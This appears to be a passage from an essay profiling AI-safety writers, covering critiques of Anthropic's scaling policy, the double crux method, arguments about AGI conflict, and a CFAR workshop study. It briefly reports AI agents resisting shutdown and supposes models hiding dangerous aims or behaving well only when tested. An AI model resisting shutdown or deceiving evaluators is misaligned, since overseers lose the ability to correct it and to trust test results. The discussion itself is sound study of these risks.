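The sale also made a partial remedy cheaper, because Anthropic could ask its evaluators to sell the stock they are allowed to, and outside investors would supply the cash. According to *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth over $40 million* (Fore, 2026), staff other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day and another 35% after the company reports its 2026 earnings. The founders are a harder case because they have about $19.9 billion each, although they have pledged to give away 80% of their stock.

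No leading AI company appears to have adopted Scholl's proposal, though Anthropic accepts the principle elsewhere. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a trust whose members are meant to be "financially disinterested" and can choose a majority of the company's directors. Anthropic also planned a class of employee stock that carries votes on a few matters but no claim on profits. However, Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, so people with a great deal of money at stake can still make the final decision.

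### Judgment calls at Anthropic

Evaluators' pay matters more when a company's rules leave more to their judgment, and Scholl thinks Anthropic's rules leave almost everything to it. The company's responsible scaling policy, introduced in September 2023, tied stricter safeguards to the dangerous capabilities its models might show. In 2024, an Anthropic employee wrote on LessWrong that staff seldom discussed safety plans in public because it was exhausting and readers were hostile. Scholl offered another explanation, that Anthropic was trying to build a mind "vastly smarter than any human" and planned to make sure this went well basically by "doing periodic vibe checks".

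Many readers objected to Scholl's one-sentence summary of the policy. One called it an obvious straw man but agreed with the basic point. Raymond Arnold, a LessWrong moderator who writes as Raemon, thought it psychologized and summarized Anthropic unfairly, though he saw some truth in it. Scholl conceded that reducing the whole policy to a sentence was probably a mistake and unnecessarily rude, but explained why he still thought the sentence was fair.

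Anthropic mainly looked for threats by having red-teamers ask models to do things. Nobody understood the models well enough to check directly for the most worrying properties, so the testers looked for distant signs of them. For example, they might test whether a model can search a computer for passwords, because it might need that skill to copy itself across the internet. Someone must then decide how much a success or failure means. Scholl found Anthropic's promised responses to the results so full of caveats that they barely constrained the company. He concluded that interpreting the results and deciding how to respond both depended on "wildly subjective judgment calls", and he expected the results to be about as reliable as a vibe check.

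One commenter defended Anthropic by arguing that if it did not build powerful AI, a less careful company would, so readers should compare it with its rivals rather than with an ideal. That may be a good reason to prefer Anthropic, but it does not address Scholl's question of whether the company could tell when a model had become dangerous.

Scholl concluded that when so much rests on judgment, the character of the judges matters. Arnold suggested that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was truly worried about people misusing AI and did not believe alignment was very hard. Scholl accepted the first part but doubted the second, because he thought Amodei would have given his arguments by then if he had any. Amodei's silence is weak evidence about his motives, since executives keep quiet for many reasons.

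Scholl also asked when would be a good time to write rules into law, if 2025 was too early. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, an Anthropic employee, replied that the question made little sense without specifying which rules. He had publicly supported SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety, and favored broad frameworks and legal liability. He tended to oppose laws that specify exact tests because the tests were so undeveloped, which is close to Scholl's reason for distrusting the company's policy.

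### What Anthropic changed in 2026

Anthropic later admitted much of the problem with testing. When it released version 3.0 of the policy on 24 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its capability thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected, and that the science of evaluation could not settle whether a model had crossed them. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial that the company supported to learn more also gave ambiguous results, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

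Scholl was less right about the effect of the policy, which left Anthropic free to decide but still made it do expensive work. Anthropic says that in doubtful cases it assumed the worst and added the safeguards. It did so in May 2025 for the level that deals mainly with chemical and biological weapons, and developed filters to block dangerous requests and answers.

Anthropic could manage that level, but doubted that it could meet the later ones alone. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company had originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also adds nonbinding public goals, on which Anthropic will grade itself, and risk reports every three to six months. In some circumstances,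 outside experts without major conflicts of interest must review these reports. Scholl had asked for a similar limit on conflicts of interest among evaluators inside the company.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz read the change to mean that Anthropic had ended its hard commitments and would now release a model when it found its own arguments reasonable. He still thought it more honest to drop the commitments openly than to break them quietly later. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise them, particularly if competitors made no similar promises.

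Nine months later, on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had nonetheless delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic had already told investors in its prospectus that safeguards against model theft had delayed frontier training by more than a month, EconoTimes reported. A month before the announcement, Mowshowitz had understood from the company's filing that it would not unilaterally slow its most advanced work.

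Anthropic's founders held billions in stock and still chose some caution, which counts against reading Scholl's essay on pay as a claim that people with stock never do. But a six-week delay is a much smaller sacrifice than abandoning a model, and forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The delay also fits Scholl's criticism of the policy, because the decision rested on the leaders' judgment both in February, when Anthropic stopped promising to pause, and in November, when it chose to delay. Scholl does not appear to have commented publicly on either decision, and it is not clear what he works on now.

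### Darwin, Carnot and Shannon

Better tests and fairer pay would not satisfy Scholl, because he doubts that current methods can align a superintelligence. He puts the chance that alignment is easy enough for prosaic methods, meaning extensions of current machine learning, at roughly 15%. He gave this figure in a discussion of whether training models for military use makes AI more dangerous, and he thought it probably did, somewhat. If prosaic methods work, they work because training shapes how powerful models behave, and in that case training a model to kill people is a bad idea. The 15% is a guess about whether these methods could suffice, not a forecast that they will. It also doesn't imply an 85% chance of disaster, because people might find other methods or not build a superintelligence.

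For the same reason, early demonstrations of AI doing alignment research do little to change Scholl's mind. He once spent some time learning how neurons encode information and found that it did not help him predict the people he knew. He expects research on how machine learning works to be similarly unhelpful for finding out whether a powerful system is working against its makers. The comparison with neuroscience is suggestive, but researchers can read and alter every number inside a model, which neuroscientists cannot do with a brain.

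Scholl wants new theory instead. Lucas Teixeira, who helped run a research program called PIBBSS, had recommended quick cycles of experiments on present-day AI rather than starting with philosophy, then moving to mathematics and finally engineering. Scholl replied that he believes most work that founded a new science used evidence somehow, but often in ways that established scientists of the time would hardly have recognized. He could not imagine Charles Darwin, the physicist Sadi Carnot or Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, describing their work as "immediate feedback loops with present day" systems, and asked whether Teixeira's program would admit them.

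Teixeira said it would. He agreed that the methods of a science change as it forms, but disagreed mainly about how strange new methods look beforehand. He said he would be surprised if Carnot and Shannon had gained nothing from the industry of their day. He opposed the idea that, because nobody can yet study a superintelligence, researchers must philosophize for a long time before doing any experiments. But he admitted, roughly as Scholl suspected, that his program currently preferred safer bets and applicants who shared its organizers' tastes.

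Carnot's case supports both of them. He wrote about steam engines, the leading technology of his time, and asked the practical question of how much work they could get from heat. He answered it by reasoning about an ideal engine that nobody could build, and tinkering with real ones might never have led him to the answer. These cases don't show how often the approach works, because historians remember the three who succeeded and few of those who spent years on a theory that led nowhere.

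Time is the other difficulty. Darwin took years to develop an idea that now seems almost obvious, and Scholl has recommended histories of science because they show how hard such steps were. When someone remarked that safety techniques count only if they are in use in time, Scholl agreed, but denied that researchers should therefore plan only for the most likely timetable. Suppose there is an 80% chance that superintelligence comes soon. A modest plan that works only in that case, and then with a probability of 2%, succeeds 1.6% of the time overall. A theory that can be finished only if superintelligence comes later, but then has a 20% chance of working, succeeds 4% of the time. These figures are invented, and if the chance of a long timetable fell from 20% to 5%, the modest plan would be more likely to succeed. Nathan Helm-Burger, who had long expected human-level AI between 2026 and 2028,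 replied that people already neglected the short timetable because it was hard to plan for.

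## Eli Tyre, Dan Keys and Kenzi Amodei

Eli Tyre has spent years trying to help people settle disputes like Scholl's with AI company employees. CFAR described his focus as bridging disagreements that seem intractable and passing on tacit knowledge, the skills people can't easily put into words. He later became Head of Strategy at Palisade Research, which says he has focused professionally on AI risk since 2015. Palisade studies how advanced AI systems behave and briefs US officials. Its fundraising appeal, *Help keep AI under human control*, reports that some AI agents resisted being shut down even when told not to.

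### How double crux works

Sabien wrote the first public explanation of double crux, which CFAR published in 2016. He named Julia Galef, Kenzi Amodei, Andrew Critch, Tyre and Anna Salamon as people experimenting with it alongside him. Tyre says he has taught it more than anyone else at CFAR. Sabien writes in *Double Crux*, a chapter of the CFAR handbook, that Tyre was also the main developer of a preparatory class on finding one's own cruxes.

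A crux is a belief that would change someone's mind if it turned out to be false. Suppose one person believes a claim, A, and another rejects it. They look for a double crux, which is a second claim, B, that they also disagree about and that matters enough that each would change their mind about A if they changed their mind about B. Once they agree that A depends on B, they can investigate B together. Ideally B is more concrete than A and easier to check. If it isn't, they look for a double crux for B.

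In *The Basic Double Crux pattern*, Tyre reduces the search for a double crux to four steps. He prefers that beginners practice them by facilitating a conversation between two other people. The facilitator restates the first person's reason until that person accepts the wording, then asks whether it is a crux for them. The facilitator then asks the second person whether they believe it too, and whether it would be a crux for them. The search is easiest when the first person accepts the wording and considers the reason a crux, and the second person doesn't believe it but would also consider it a crux.

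In an invented example, Maya wants governments to pause the training of more powerful AI models and Daniel doesn't. Tyre usually starts with whoever is making the more positive claim, so the facilitator asks Maya for her reason. After some discussion, she settles on the claim that companies could not tell whether a more powerful model was hiding dangerous aims. If she learned that they could, she would stop supporting the pause. Daniel thinks the companies' tests would catch such a model, but he would support the pause if he learned that they wouldn't, so the claim is a double crux.

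They then try to find out whether the tests work. One team could train twenty models, give some of them a hidden aim, and ask a second team to identify those. Daniel would change his mind if the second team did badly, but Maya would not change hers if it did well, because a more powerful model might recognize the test and behave well during it. Her next crux is whether results on today's models carry over to stronger ones, which nobody can check until the stronger ones exist. The conversation has still helped, since Daniel now knows that more good results of the same kind will not persuade her.

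Sabien's explanation included a five-step procedure: find a disagreement, make it specific, look for cruxes, imagine each side being right, and repeat. He admitted that CFAR had not "quite locked down" how to do the third step. Tyre does not endorse the procedure. In *New post: Some things I think about Double Crux and related topics*, he writes that people seldom find double cruxes by drawing up separate lists and comparing them. More often, one person makes a point and the other checks whether it would change their mind.

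### Where it breaks down

Tyre finds that people usually have cruxes even when they object that their opinion rests on many small reasons, none of which is a crux. He has a statistical argument for expecting this. Suppose Alice and Bob each weigh 50 independent considerations about a pause, and each consideration is as likely to push one way as the other. The chance that at least 35 push Alice one way while at least 35 push Bob the other is about 1 in 46,000. When two people disagree that strongly, something probably connects their reasons, such as how much each trusts large companies, and the crux is likely to be there.

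The argument works less well for milder disagreements. If Alice sees 27 considerations in favor of a pause and Bob sees 23, they reach opposite conclusions but may have no deeper disagreement to find. An underlying belief, such as trust in companies, can also be too vague to test. In these cases, Tyre sometimes has people write down every consideration and discuss them one at a time. He says this needs paper and a firm facilitator, because people jump between topics unless they can see that nobody will forget their other concerns.

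A second difficulty is that some people would change their minds only if they were wrong about two things at once. Daniel, for example, might support a pause only if the tests failed and China also agreed to stop. Tyre calls such pairs conjunctive cruxes and says they are common. One commenter who had taken CFAR's training complained that the training had ignored them.

Tyre's method can also produce a useless crux. A man who had practiced it in one of Tyre's sessions was arguing about whether advertising does more harm than good, and the double crux turned out to be how bad its harms are, which was nearly the original question. Tyre responded by adding a passage on how to reduce a long explanation to a clear claim, though he was not confident that this would have helped most.

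Other commenters doubted that people would cooperate at all. One thought that almost everyone refuses to imagine that a deeply held belief is false, and another suggested replacing the tea and cancer in Tyre's example with advanced AI and existential risk. Tyre agreed that this is harder in heated conversations, and sometimes impossible. He added that people resist in public because calling a claim a crux can sound like endorsing it. He prefers to set aside at least four hours for real conversations, and spends most of that time calming defensive reactions and translating one person's ideas into terms the other can use.

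He thinks the method suits two people who must make a decision together and have strong intuitions about it. It could help two researchers who run a project, but he doubts it can coordinate more than about six people. An international pause would involve far more. He also writes that incentives strongly shape beliefs, which makes him less hopeful about all such tools. An AI company employee with millions of dollars in stock might sincerely search for cruxes and still miss one.

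Tyre bases these judgments on long practice and offers no trial comparing double crux with ordinary conversation. He doubts that most workshop participants learned to find double cruxes in a class of 55 to 70 minutes, and says he needs about three hours to teach one person the basics. Many CFAR alumni therefore probably know the idea of a crux better than the method. Tyre considers spreading that idea the most important thing the class did.

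### Whether someone must strike first

Tyre (2023) called the outlook "gloomy" in *My current summary of the state of AI risk*, published that February, and pointed to the rapid progress companies had made by building larger models. His most developed argument about strategy followed on 20 October, in *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities as broad as a person's). He examined Yudkowsky's claim that safety requires a "pivotal act", a decisive step that stops anyone from switching on a hostile superintelligence, and asked what would have to be true of a conflict between powerful AI systems for that claim to follow.

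He found two conditions. First, there must be some form of attack in which either offense beats defense or a small advantage in intelligence outweighs a large one in resources. To illustrate the latter, he imagines two AIs commanding fleets of drones and asks how many extra drones the less intelligent one would need to keep up. Second, someone must be able to prepare the attack cheaply or secretly. Nuclear weapons meet the first condition but not the second, because they need scarce uranium and difficult engineering, so only about nine countries have them.

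If either condition fails, many reasonably well-aligned AI systems might together defend against a hostile one. That also requires the best system to be only slightly ahead of the next and the others not to conspire with it. Tyre doubts that people will be so lucky, because an attacker chooses where to attack and needs only one weak point. If there are 50 possible forms of attack and each has an independent 5% chance of meeting both conditions, the chance that at least one does is 92%. At 1% each, the chance is still about 40%, and new technology keeps adding forms of attack.

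The post drew two comments, both broadly in agreement. Tyre summarized a better objection from a reader in a footnote. The reader argued that Russia had many ways to attack Ukraine and still failed to defeat it. Even a weapon that succeeds in one area may not win a war. German submarines severely disrupted Allied shipping in the First World War, but Germany still lost. The reader concluded that the calculation should count only attacks that would decide the whole conflict, which have been rare in history.

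Tyre was unsure how to answer. He suggested that most aggressors want to take territory rather than destroy it, and that Russia could destroy Ukraine with nuclear weapons. He also thought people might remember mainly the evenly matched conflicts, because one-sided ones end quickly or never begin. The nuclear example shows that a decisive weapon can exist, but also that a country can own one for decades without using it, partly because it fears retaliation. An AI might not fear retaliation, but that depends on its goals and position, which Tyre's two conditions leave out.

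One commenter proposed a later deadline, with people waiting until they could tell whether an AI was hostile, then acting before it had enough resources to do much harm. This would avoid stopping a friendly system, but it depends on the kind of test that Maya and Daniel could not agree on.

Tyre would accept a pivotal act by a country or a coalition of countries as well as by a single laboratory, which brings him close to Sabien's hope for institutions that can order a stop. But he assumed that humanity could not at the time enforce bans on dangerous technologies in advance. If it could, he thought, it should simply ban AGI.

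### Preparing for the end, and for plans that fail

On 30 March 2021, Tyre asked LessWrong how to prepare for "final crunch time", the last months or years in which people could still work on alignment. He reasoned that if most of the important research happens then, people should prepare beforehand. Researchers would need access to the most advanced systems. They could spend a week or a month each year working with no limit on cost, to learn what made them productive and how much rest gave the best results. One commenter asked who would decide that this period had begun. If nobody settled that beforehand, people could waste much of the time arguing about it.

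Tyre returned to the timing of plans in late 2025, in LessWrong comments on a post comparing responses to the risk of misaligned AI. Drawing on another commenter's points, he observed that many plans rely on countries keeping up an arrangement for years or decades even though each could gain by leaving it. He therefore wanted to know how much a plan would have achieved if the arrangement collapsed early. If governments agreed to hold back AI for 30 years but the agreement lasted only 10, AI systems doing alignment research at a steady rate would have finished about a third of it. A plan to genetically engineer exceptionally intelligent people to do the research might have produced nothing, because the children would still be growing up.

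This favors using AI for alignment research, but only if AI can do that research, which Tyre called the more important crux. Scholl and others doubt that early demonstrations show much.

In the same discussion, Tyre defended the idea that AI used only for biotechnology could deliver a large share of AI's benefits, but the other commenter thought the share would be tiny. Tyre came to understand the objection to be that narrow systems are much less useful than general ones, and that a general system specialized for biology would bring back the danger. He had published no new full post on LessWrong since March 2024, so brief exchanges like this one are the best guide to his more recent thinking.

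### Dan Keys and the workshop study

Dan Keys tried to measure what changed after a whole workshop, whereas Tyre relied on experience to judge one technique. Keys has a master's degree in social psychology from Cornell and had published on the science of human rationality. His *2015 Longitudinal Study* compared what people reported about a week before a CFAR workshop with what they reported about a year later. It covered workshops from February 2014 to April 2015. Of the 196 people who completed the first survey, 135 (69%) took the second. Their average age was about 27.

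The table shows some of his results. Effect size is the average change divided by the spread of scores before the workshop, so a gain of 0.3 would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 62nd percentile.

| Measure | Effect size | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Effective approaches to projects | 0.45 | Yes |
| Emotions help more than they hinder | 0.41 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with work or study | 0.36 | Yes |
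| Rate of finding useful techniques | 0.34 | Yes |
| Conscientiousness | 0.24 | Yes |
| Happiness | 0.19 | Yes |
| Score on a reasoning puzzle | 0.19 | No |
| Income | 0.05 | No |
| Hours worked | −0.10 | No |

Thirteen of the 24 measures improved significantly. Chance would produce about one such result, so participants' answers had almost certainly changed. But Keys had no control group. If similar people who didn't attend had become 0.30 more satisfied with their work over the same year, the workshop would account for only 0.06 of the 0.36 increase. CFAR had run a small randomized trial in 2012, but Keys decided against another because it would have required finding people who wanted to attend and making them wait a year.

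Keys looked for other signs that participants would have improved anyway. Conscientiousness normally rises by about 0.03 a year at that age, far less than the 0.24 he found. People who took the second survey after a longer gap had not improved more than the others, which is evidence against steady personal growth as the explanation. But people may sign up when they feel stuck and recover within a few months, and the surveys could not rule this out because nobody took the second one sooner than about six months after the first. He asked the staff whether participants tended to arrive at a high or low point in their lives. The five who answered leaned very slightly toward high, but all stressed that they were guessing.

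The 31% who didn't answer seem a smaller problem. If none of them had changed, every effect would shrink by about a third. For the last two workshops, Keys followed up with people until 88% had answered, and the average effect was the same as for the full sample.

Most of the measures were also self-reports. A workshop can teach participants which answers sound good, and even a control group that did not attend would not reveal this. Keys gave the example of planning for obstacles, the habit that Murphyjitsu trains, which improved more than anything else on the projects scale. As a check, he was collecting reports from two friends of each participant.

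The study's biggest gap, given CFAR's later focus on AI, is that it hardly tested whether people reasoned better. Keys did not set out to measure the accuracy of participants' beliefs or their effect on the world. He included four tests of reasoning errors, but three were too weak to detect the error even before the workshop. On the fourth, a logic puzzle, 34% answered correctly before the workshop and 43% after, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The study therefore gave Salamon little evidence that the workshops could serve the aim she announced a year later. Keys did not discuss AI in the study, so it does not show his views on the subject.

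### Recruiting for AI safety

Neither Keys's study nor CFAR's press kit includes a count of people who moved into AI safety. The clearest count is the three researchers MIRI found with the help of the 2015 summer program. CFAR had invited people who were already promising, so some of the three might have joined MIRI anyway.

Tyre asked Sabien in a comment for details of his charges against CFAR, and supplied some himself about the later recruiting at the AI Risk for Computer Scientists workshops. He said the workshops openly recruited for MIRI and were part of a long job interview, yet about a quarter of the content was circling. Staff could spend days in deep personal conversation with someone and then quickly decide in a meeting that the person was not good enough. Tyre said this could feel callous, but he thought the staff had handled it well and knew of no participant they had exploited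 or treated badly.

He was in a position to know, but he was defending his own work, and people MIRI turned down might not have told him how they felt. He invited anyone with contrary information to share it. His account covers only the workshops whose purpose was public, while Sabien complained about agendas that staff had not disclosed.

### Kenzi Amodei

There is much less public information about Kenzi Amodei's work. CFAR lists her job titles but gives no biography. Sabien gives the most specific account of her contributions, crediting her for her experiments with double crux. Neither source mentions any later work by her on AI or her views on it.
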